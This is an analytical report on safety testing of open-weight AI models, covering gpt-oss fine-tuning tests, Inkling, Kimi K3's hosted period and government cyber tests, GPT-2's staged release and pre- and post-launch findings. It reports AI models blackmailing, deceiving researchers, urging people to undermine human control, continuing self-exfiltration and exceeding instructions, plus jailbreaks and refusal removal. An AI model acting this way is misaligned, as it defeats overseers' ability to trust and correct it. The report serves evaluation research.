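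The researchers wanted to find out whether either version reached the level that OpenAI calls High, which in biology means helping novices enough that they could create a known biological threat. They also wanted to know how much the release would add to what people could already do with other open models. They compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below High. In biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what a determined user might get out of the ordinary one.

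### Results in biology

| Biology test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus answer) | Above the first, below the second |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published lab procedures | 54% (consensus answer) | Below |
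| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The released model scored zero on the questions in the first row because it refused to answer them. After the extra training, it outscored the experts, so testing only the released version would have missed this ability.

OpenAI's case that gpt-oss is below High in biology rests mainly on the last two rows. Both tests measure whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure went wrong, a skill that people mostly learn in the lab. That is a sensible place to look for a bottleneck, but the evidence is limited. TroubleshootingBench compares models with experts on 52 questions, so each is worth almost two percentage points.

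In the paper, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on the practical-knowledge test and lower on the others. SecureBio helped run four more tests, on which the model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. In a wider assessment that included red-teaming by hand, SecureBio rated the model below o3 in reliability and depth. The paper's scores come from a near-final checkpoint and the model card's from the released version, so the two sets aren't exactly comparable.

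### Little gain in hacking

Extra training helped much less with hacking. The researchers trained the model on 264 competition puzzles and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The trained version did slightly better than the original on those, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it still scored three points below o3. They also tried five simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. No model completed any of them without hints. (The paper reports some success with hints, the model card none.)

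Removing the model's refusals made no difference because the original had never refused in these tests. A web browser rarely helped. Most failures came from a lack of general competence. The model managed its time badly, had trouble with its tools or gave up too soon on promising ideas. Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, but none added more than four points.

An attacker can also keep trying. The researchers estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. That many attempts on a live system would probably give an attacker away, but someone looking for flaws in open-source code could make them in private.

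### A comparison that changed during testing

On most of the biology tests, another open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. But on TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of all three of the other models, even before its extra training. The comparison probably exaggerates the added risk, because the researchers hadn't fine-tuned the other models or given them the same tools.

When the work began, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, too late for SecureBio's tests. OpenAI's follow-up comparisons found that both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. Releasing gpt-oss therefore added less risk than it would have before those models came out, although gpt-oss was no less capable. OpenAI postponed the release that summer. When a developer waits, the risk added by its release can shrink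 in this way without the model becoming any safer.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. The company then published the weights. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to that decision.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to comment on its method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. They also had an hour to question the researchers. METR did not test gpt-oss for this review or judge whether OpenAI should publish it.

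METR marked six of its 17 recommendations as urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, though METR's table adds up to eight. The model card gives only combined figures for the three reviewers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 urgent ones.

Any proposed work could take at most 14 business days, which was enough time to correct and rerun a benchmark but not to run anything like Active Site's biology trial. Proposals also had to rely on data that OpenAI could obtain.

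The review's most important result concerned ProtocolQA, which METR concentrated on because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests METR considered. A model's ProtocolQA score could therefore decide whether it counted as High. An early version of the test overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. The correction made gpt-oss look safer, but an error in the opposite direction could just as easily have hidden a danger.

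Other changes made the experiment more demanding. OpenAI gave the model more training in finding faults in laboratory procedures and added TroubleshootingBench, which uses procedures that can't be found online. It also replaced an outdated virology test and separated refusals from real failures in its results.

OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best, which OpenAI expected to add little. Another was to stop using ProtocolQA to set the danger level because it reflects real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept ProtocolQA because dropping it would have left a major gap.

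### What the review left open

METR also asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, but OpenAI has not published any and described the decision as holistic. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss fell short of the experts on two tests, but not how close it came to High or whether passing one of those tests would have stopped the release.

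The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might mean no harm, but other people would need very little skill to misuse its model.

Such a company might also train the model on the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Wallace and colleagues accept that this could raise the model's abilities further than their own training did. But they found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut back in the same way. The filtering may therefore not have removed much ability, so restoring the data might not add much.

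METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. At OpenAI's request, METR deleted a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says its conclusions did not change.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026 and those of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. It published its fuller account of the safety tests on 31 July.

Thinking Machines' own staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and how well the models could apply it. They also tried a wide range of harmful requests, including some in which a model worked as an agent with tools. A third set of tests paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The company said the results were in line with those of other open-weight models. The four outside organisations with early access found nothing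 that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allow.

Thinking Machines then trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. These versions provided no new help and remained comparable to existing open models. Thinking Machines calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but it reports only removing the refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. With gpt-oss, removing refusals and improving its use of a browser accounted for most of the gain in biology, so the shorter study may have identified much of the danger, though it didn't test what a specialist with good data might add.

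Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Inkling's ordinary benchmark scores give this some support. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer work, while GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. Someone who wanted a free model for hacking would probably have chosen GLM-5.2. Inkling is also well behind the best hosted models, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for only light testing of such models.

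Inkling-Small slightly outscored the larger Inkling on several coding and agent tests, and its compressed version can run on one Nvidia B300 chip, whereas Inkling's needs four. An attacker with little money might well prefer it. Thinking Machines says it considered whether a release would make harmful abilities easier to use, but the safety section of its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) is nearly identical to Inkling's and does not discuss the lower cost.

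Neither card gives scores for dangerous abilities. The only safety scores measure how the models handle harmful and harmless requests. Inkling, for example, scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). These scores are useful to users of the original model, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals they measure.

Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, noted that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs. Thinking Machines did not disclose how long its internal tests, the outsiders' access or the fine-tuning study lasted. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on the day of Inkling's launch that the company was holding back Inkling-Small's weights until it had finished testing. It released them 15 days later, but the testing may have begun long before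 the launch. OpenAI did not say how long its gpt-oss experiment took either, so neither release helps much in deciding how many days such a test needs.

### How long a result stays valid

A result like OpenAI's shows only that a strong team, using the methods and data it had at the time, failed to train the model up to a certain level of danger. That is far better evidence of safety than a refusal rate. In hacking, even the trained model could not complete a simple simulated attack by itself, which was a good reason to think publication was safe for the time being. But the weights remain available to anyone who later finds a better way to train the model.

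The failures in hacking may be especially easy to overcome. Developers work hard to improve how AI agents manage time and use tools, and outsiders can train an open model in these general skills too. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, describes research that used further training to produce more capable open-weight security agents. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised a small open model's scores by about six and ten percentage points on two tests of analysing security threats, but slightly lowered its score on one test of security knowledge.

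Analysing threats is different from carrying out an attack, and a small model probably has more room to improve than gpt-oss, which had already received a lot of this kind of training. So these gains don't contradict OpenAI's result, but they are a reason not to assume that the few points its researchers gained are the most anyone could gain.

Casper and colleagues give more reasons for caution. Small amounts of fine-tuning, or letting a model reason in several rounds, can raise its abilities well above what its developer advertised. The choice of training examples also makes a large difference, and researchers don't yet know which attacks a test has to include. Thousands of steps of harmful training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. OpenAI imitated a single well-funded attacker, but thousands of attackers with less money can together try more variations than any one team.

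The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* tells developers to test again after any material change in training methods, tools or the form of release. After publication, developers can use a bad result only to warn defenders and to inform their decision about the next model.

A finding of small added risk holds up differently over time, because each new open model makes the older ones matter less. But small increases can add up when many developers rely on the same argument. If ten releases in a row each raise the best open model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities by three points, each developer can truthfully report a small increase, yet the score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

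A developer can account for better fine-tuning methods by requiring a model to score below the danger level by some margin. If further training has recently added ten points to the scores of similar models, a model that is five points below the danger level is too close to publish. Nobody outside OpenAI can apply that check to gpt-oss, because the company has not published its danger level.

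## Hosting a model first and publishing the weights later: GPT-2 and Kimi K3

OpenAI and Thinking Machines ran their worst-case tests in private. A developer can also gather evidence by hosting a model for public use before publishing its weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in this order in July 2026, with only eleven days between the two steps. OpenAI released GPT-2 over nearly nine months in 2019, publishing the weights of small versions first and holding back the larger ones, but it never hosted the model.

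### What hosted use can reveal

The main advantage of hosting a model first is that many people use it. Suppose the model has a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations. A team that tries 10,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while a service with a million conversations a day will produce it about ten times daily. Someone still has to notice the fault. Users complain about wrong answers, but a user who gets help with a crime won't report it, so the developer has to search its logs for such cases.

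Outside testers can also start immediately. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, had results for K3 on 17 July, the day after its hosted launch. On a test of factual knowledge, K3 answered 46% of questions correctly, up from 33% for Moonshot's earlier K2.6. But the hallucination rate, which measures how readily a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, rose from 39% to 51%.

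A hosted period is less useful for learning about serious misuse. Someone planning an attack has good reason to avoid a monitored server if they can run a private copy a week later. A developer that has announced a release date for the weights may therefore see little misuse in its logs partly because attackers are waiting for that date.

A hosted period also can't show what people will do to the model once they have the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover malicious fine-tuning. Hosted users can't try this unless the developer offers fine-tuning as a service.

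A company that hosts a model can cut off even ordinary safety tests. For *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) sent questions about dangerous biology to several models, including one of OpenAI's for comparison. OpenAI then revoked the access key, citing prohibited biological use. Its system had no easy way to tell a safety test from the misuse being tested for, which is a problem for any independent tester who hasn't made arrangements in advance.

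### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and wrote more fluent prose than earlier models. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published only the smallest version and promised to discuss its approach again in six months.

| Date | Version whose weights OpenAI published |
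|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million parameters |
| May 2019 | 355 million |
| August 2019 | 774 million |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion |

Each release gave OpenAI evidence for deciding about the next one. Anyone could retrain the published versions, which a hosted release would not have allowed, and OpenAI looked for signs of misuse before the next release. It also gave larger versions to outside researchers before publishing them. A team at Cornell University studied how believable people found the model's text, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. A group at the University of Oregon studied its biases, and one at the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still recognise the model's output after it was fine-tuned.

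In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found people discussing how GPT-2 could be used for spam and phishing, but no working code for doing so. The Middlebury researchers had shown that someone could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be enough on its own.

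The Cornell result probably bears most directly on the release decision. People rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version at 6.72 and the largest version at 6.91. OpenAI said the small difference between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model. Outside researchers with access to the model had therefore measured its marginal risk before the weights were published.

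Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity with GPT-2, which the press was soon calling too dangerous to release, and complained that they couldn't check OpenAI's results. Others pointed out that any competent group could build its own version. In August 2019, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter replica that had taken about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI held back its own largest model for another eleven weeks, which can't have prevented much misuse when a replica was already public.

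The critics were probably right that GPT-2 posed little danger. But "no strong evidence of misuse" is weak support for that view, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of the nine months, and the most capable abusers would have tried hardest to avoid detection. OpenAI's method was better than its threat assessment, because it set no fixed date for the final step and let outsiders retrain something close to the real model first.

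Developers could still publish a smaller model from the same family before the large one, but they would have to check that the smaller model is weaker. Inkling-Small matched or beat its larger counterpart on several tests.

### Eleven days with Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Its Hugging Face page had a countdown and a button to request an email "the moment the weights are public". With less than two days to go, 230 people were waiting.

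Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, the day it had promised (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*; Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026). Moonshot released its detailed technical report at the same time, so outsiders who tested K3 during the hosted period did not have it.

For those eleven days, anyone who wanted to use K3 had to buy access that Moonshot controlled. After that, other companies could sell it too, and most charged the same price as Moonshot. The new licence requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot was also reportedly preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong (Gordon, 2026). Moonshot therefore had commercial reasons for a short hosted period, whether or not anyone used the time for testing.

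### The joint government test

The UK and US governments used the period before the weights were published to assess Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the hosted launch and four days before the weights. CAISI had been much slower with Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, reporting on it five weeks after its weights were published.

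The institutes ran two main tests. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it gets credit for each stage it reaches on the way. The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

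The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
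| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in the network, out of 32 | 11 on average | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. As that headline suggests, the press focused on the gap between K3 and the leading American models. The institutes also put that gap first.

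The comparison with GLM-5.2 matters more to a decision about publishing weights than the comparison with the American models. Those models are all hosted, and the institutes tested them with their safeguards off, so an ordinary user can't get that performance from them. GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model at hacking, and K3 beat it on both tests. The four publicly released models that the institutes had already seen complete the network attack were all closed, so K3 was apparently the first model to complete it that people would soon be able to download.

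K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. That was useful during the hosted period, when Moonshot could still have added filters, but it hardly affects the risk from publishing the weights, since people can remove trained refusals.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. With one success in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. An attacker who has the weights can also try again, and at a true rate of 10%, twenty attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that a full-length run on the same network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so even if K3 cost several times as much, twenty attempts would cost only a few thousand dollars.

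A real network would be much harder to attack. The simulated one had no defenders or security software, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. The institutes concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it access.

None of the 41 attempts at arbitrary code execution succeeded, but by the rule of three, the true success rate on similar tasks could still be about 7%.

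### Why the result was preliminary

The institutes used only a small set of tests, which they attributed to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" without saying what those were. One likely problem with hosted testing is that every question passes through the developer's servers, which could expose secret test questions. The institutes estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They had used a wider range of tasks for every other model, so the estimate for K3 was less precise.

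They reported nothing on biology, chemistry or retrained versions of K3. The score therefore measured the model as Moonshot served it, and was published just before people could modify the model.

There is some reason to think retraining could matter for K3. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 came close to the best Western models on popular benchmarks but was far behind in hacking and mathematics. It suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 on the outputs of stronger models (distillation). If a generally strong model is weak in one field because it had little good training there, somebody else can supply that training. Applying this to K3 is a guess that rests on the guess about distillation, but an adversarial fine-tuning test would have checked it directly.

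UK AISI and CAISI updated their assessment on 12 August without stating what had changed. The main results were the same as before, since Agarwal's audit, dated 10 August, already quotes the 32%, the zero out of 41 and the 17 steps. The updated version still describes the release of the weights as upcoming, so the update evidently didn't add a test of the weights.

### What testers found with the weights

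UK AISI said in July that it intended to test K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were out. As of 25 November, its blog listed no such test, though the institute may have tested K3 without publishing the results. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's account of a hacking evaluation, dated 25 to 28 July, in which its AI agents acted against real people and organisations. It isn't known whether this delayed any work on K3.

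Private testers filled some of the gap. The security company Irregular ran K3 on its own machines and reported the results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 did well on short technical tasks such as forging certificates and exploiting browsers. It was also the first open-weight model that Irregular had seen solve a task in CyScenarioBench, a set of long, multi-stage attacks. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that set at the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve its tasks only in early 2026. K3 made some progress on Irregular's hardest tests, which require a model to find new flaws in real software, but solved none of them.

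The early result has held up so far. Irregular agrees with the two institutes that K3 is better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and worse than the strongest closed models. It also found that K3 can keep a long attack going after repeated setbacks, for which the July test's single complete run was only weak evidence. But Irregular doesn't report retraining the model either. Four months after the release, the published tests still hadn't measured how well K3 could hack after being trained to do so.

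Agarwal's audit is the most direct comparison between the hosted model and the published weights. It ran one set of tests on K3 through Moonshot's own service, with a filter in place and the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on. It ran another set on the official weights on a different company's servers, with no filter and the reasoning switched off.

| Test | Moonshot's service | Published weights |
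|---|---|---|
| Blackmailed someone in a scenario that tempted it to | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score under pressure to lie | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Tried to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |

These figures don't quite show that a hosted period reveals very little about a model's behaviour after release, because Agarwal removed the filter and switched off reasoning at the same time. Nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the five- to sixfold rise in blackmail. Running the weights with reasoning switched on would have helped to separate the two effects, and anyone with the hardware can still do it.

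The last row is easier to interpret. Moonshot's filter returned empty answers to most harmless requests in the test and to 93% of a set of biology questions, so a tester who used only the hosted service would have measured the filter. When run directly from its weights, the model refused 4% of harmless requests and 86.5% of unsafe ones, which is fairly sensible behaviour for an unaltered model. The two institutes met no such obstacle when they asked K3 to hack, so Moonshot may have filtered biology much more strictly than hacking.

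Agarwal also read 100 of K3's responses by hand. All of them included a remark that the model was being tested, and 53 mentioned Anthropic, whose published experiments the scenarios copied. Good behaviour in those scenarios is therefore hard to interpret for either version.

Other reports appeared after the weights were published. In August, a security firm said K3 had got out of its test environment, but eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* makes clear that the model looked up answers online and did not attack anyone.

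### The next Kimi model

Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November, again eleven days later. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that this time the company tried to reduce the danger beforehand by removing hacking-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

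Removing data is a better precaution for published weights than a filter, because a downloader can't undo it as easily as switching off a filter. However, the stated aim is looser than it sounds, because the absolute frontier includes the best closed models. K3 was already far behind those when it became the strongest open model at hacking. A developer could meet the same standard while making free hacking tools much more powerful than before.

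K3.1 Pro was available through an API from the first day, and two governments had tested K3 that way within a week. Maier (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until the weights were out. Without the weights, though, outsiders could not check how easily someone could train the hacking skills back in. Maier also infers that the new model shares K3's base and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it may retain some of what K3 learned about hacking early on, and K3 itself remains free to download.

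### Weights that follow months or years later

Some developers publish a model's weights only when it is no longer their best model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began offering its chatbot Grok to a small group of users in November 2023 and published the weights of Grok-1 on 17 March 2024. It released Grok 2 as a hosted model in August 2024 and published its weights a year later, when it was already selling Grok 4.

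A year of hosted use is long enough to expose many ordinary faults. The marginal risk of publishing the weights also falls during that year as rival open models catch up. Both happen even if nobody runs safety tests, so a long gap between hosting a model and publishing its weights isn't evidence of careful evaluation.

The published version may also differ from the one people used. For Grok-1, xAI released the raw model from before it was trained for conversation, so the public had spent four months using a different version. For the later release, xAI called the files Grok 2, while Musk called the model Grok 2.5. Anyone relying on hosted users' experience has to find out which version they had.

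### Stages with a purpose

Thinking Machines has proposed a more deliberate sequence. Access would begin with a limited group using the model through an API, then widen to the general public under monitoring, and might eventually extend to the weights. A hosted fine-tuning service would sit between ordinary hosted use and publication. Each stage has its own job:

- Defenders get the model early, so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it gave to a small group of trusted organisations.
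- Vetted defenders can then fine-tune it to build protective tools. The winning team in a US government contest fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.
- Vetted safety researchers get access to the model's internal workings and can study the most it could do in dangerous fields.
- The public uses it under monitoring, while the developer studies patterns of misuse that might grow once the controls are gone.

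The fine-tuning stage addresses the biggest weakness of a period in which the model is only hosted. It also increases the risk of misuse, but by less than publishing the weights would. Thinking Machines accepts that each expansion of access helps some attackers as well as defenders, and that the stages must move quickly because defensive work loses its value once the model is outdated.

The company says its stages need not end in publication. At each step, the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and a model held back today might be safe to release later. But the company has not yet specified what evidence would justify moving on, how to treat uncertain results, what should halt the process or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Thinking Machines promised more detail on evaluations, access and stop conditions. Without stop conditions, a developer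 can complete every stage on schedule and claim that this made the release careful. The company also had not tried the full sequence on Inkling, whose weights it published on launch day.

### A test or a marketing interval

Moonshot's eleven-day countdown to publishing Kimi K3's weights built an audience. It also left time for a government assessment, which defenders could read before the weights came out. But Moonshot's page gave a date and no conditions, so nothing visible tied publication to the assessment. Because publication was already settled, even good tests during the hosted period had little chance of delaying or stopping it.

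A hosted stage would be a real test only if the developer said before the hosted launch which results would delay or cancel the release of the weights, and left the release date open until testers had reported. The developer would also need to give a few testers the model without its filters and let them retrain it on the developer's servers. The public would need only ordinary access. For K3, the two institutes would have needed the deeper access from about the first day, because their selective tests of the unaltered model took a week.

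The developer should also publish the same version that people tested. It could post a digital fingerprint of the weight files on the day of the hosted launch, so that anyone could later check that the files hadn't changed. That wouldn't prove that the hosted service was running those files, but testers could compare its answers with those from the published weights.

Testers have to report early enough before the release for someone to act on their findings. Moonshot had four days. If the institutes had found that K3 could take over a browser in 20 of the 41 tasks, as the strongest American models did, Moonshot would have had to cancel a release it was counting down to the minute, or publish anyway.

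## Problems found before launch and problems found only afterwards

UK AISI and CAISI reported on Kimi K3 four days before its weights came out, and Moonshot released them on schedule. In other cases, testers have found problems serious enough that developers changed a model or stopped its launch. Some faults became known only after thousands of people had copies of the model. Comparing these cases is the most direct way to examine whether more testing time would have helped, although the public record covers problems found after launch much better than those found before.

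### Found before launch

| When | Problem | Who found it, and with what access | Time taken | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 22 May 2025 | An early Claude Opus 4 readily took part in deception and sabotage | Apollo Research, with an early checkpoint | Not published | Continue training, which it did |
| From May 2025 | More than a dozen flaws in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | UK AISI, with prototypes and internal details | About three months, in rounds | Repair them and have the institute try again |
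| By September 2025 | Ways around the filters on Claude models | CAISI and UK AISI, with prototypes | Not published | Repair or redesign the filters |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra misled people and exceeded its instructions | OpenAI's own researchers | Not published | Call off the launch, which it did |

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early checkpoint for sabotage and deception. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found that the checkpoint deceived people strategically more than any other leading model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. Apollo thought the model's attempts to undermine its developers would probably have failed, but still advised against deploying this version "either internally or externally".

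Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It blamed most of this behaviour on a simpler fault, the checkpoint's tendency to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none used the kind of instructions a normal product would have. Anthropic worked on the fault in several rounds of further training, partly by restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out.

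Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Based on similar scenarios of its own, it believed the final model behaved about as well as those already in use. A commenter in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it strange to hire Apollo, receive such a strong warning and not hire it again. The commenter thought it far worse that other companies neither admitted the risks nor took reasonable precautions. The criticism of Anthropic is fair, because only Anthropic had judged whether its fix worked, and a second run would have taken Apollo much less work than the first since it already had its scenarios.

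Some problems that Anthropic found before launch were still there at release. In tests set up to look as if Opus 4 had already copied itself off the company's servers, the model usually continued the escape. Ordinary training did little to discourage this, and Anthropic added targeted training only very late, so the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. The company didn't see an immediate threat because it trusted its security to keep the weights in, but a developer about to publish the weights can't rely on that defence.

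OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes repeated rounds of testing and repair. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to keep GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, from helping with biological weapons. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work on almost any forbidden request. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again.

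This work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and produced more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws. Depending on the flaw, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its rules, or trained its filters further. The institute tested the whole product as well as the model's answers, so it also found faulty settings that let harmful material through without any check. Towards the end, it could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many alarms, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

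OpenAI did not publish how long each repair took. At the average pace of a dozen reports in three months, a one-week test would have produced one or two. The true figure might be higher, since testers usually find the easy flaws first. But the institute also needed time to learn how the system worked, and some of its later attacks were possible only because it had seen earlier versions.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Government testers found flaws both before and after deployment. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because patching that attack alone would not have stopped related ones. A redesign like that needs more than a few days before launch. However, nearly all the repairs at both companies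 were to filters, monitoring and product settings, which do not protect published weights.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reports that in internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't tell people about some of the things it had or hadn't done.

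News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or postponed it. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls it a delay. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said only that this version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against unauthorised behaviour.

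This is the clearest public example of a developer finding a problem and choosing not to release. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, and they presumably had all the access they wanted. But the circumstances made it unusually easy to stop. GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month, so customers already had a new model to use. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, it had paused the training of its most advanced models, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A company with an older product and less press attention might have launched anyway.

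### Few early finds for open weights

Few comparable cases are documented for open-weight models. OpenAI's fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss and the government test of Kimi K3 both took place before publication, but neither prevented the model's release. Moonshot did remove hacking-related data from the training of its next model, K3.1 Pro. If the K3 results prompted that decision, they influenced how the next model was trained but came too late to change K3.

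Few problems are found before launch partly because developers run few tests before then. Most of the 37 open-weight model families in RAND's 2026 review fulfilled none of the practices it looked for, so their developers may have had nothing to report. Some may also have found and corrected a fault without mentioning it. Or a developer may have found something alarming and kept the weights private without saying why, in which case outsiders would see only a closed model, or no model at all.

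### Found after the weights were out

Once a developer has published a model's weights, testers no longer need its permission. The problems below that were found only after launch were reported by academics, contestants, a government institute and the security company CrowdStrike, which published its results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

| Reported | Model | Problem | Who found it, and with what access | Delay after release | What anyone could still do |
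|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Stable Diffusion | Child abuse images in the data behind it | Stanford researchers, with the public dataset | 16 months | Clean the dataset for future models |
| September 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | Weaknesses that appear when it works as an agent | Academics, with the published model | About a month | Use the results for the next model |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and two later models | Weak defences against jailbreaks and hijacking | CAISI, with the published models | 8 months for R1 | Warn users, or publish a better version |
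| September 2025, in full in November | DeepSeek-R1 | Less secure code when a prompt mentions certain groups | CrowdStrike, with the weights | 8 months | Warn users, or publish a better version |
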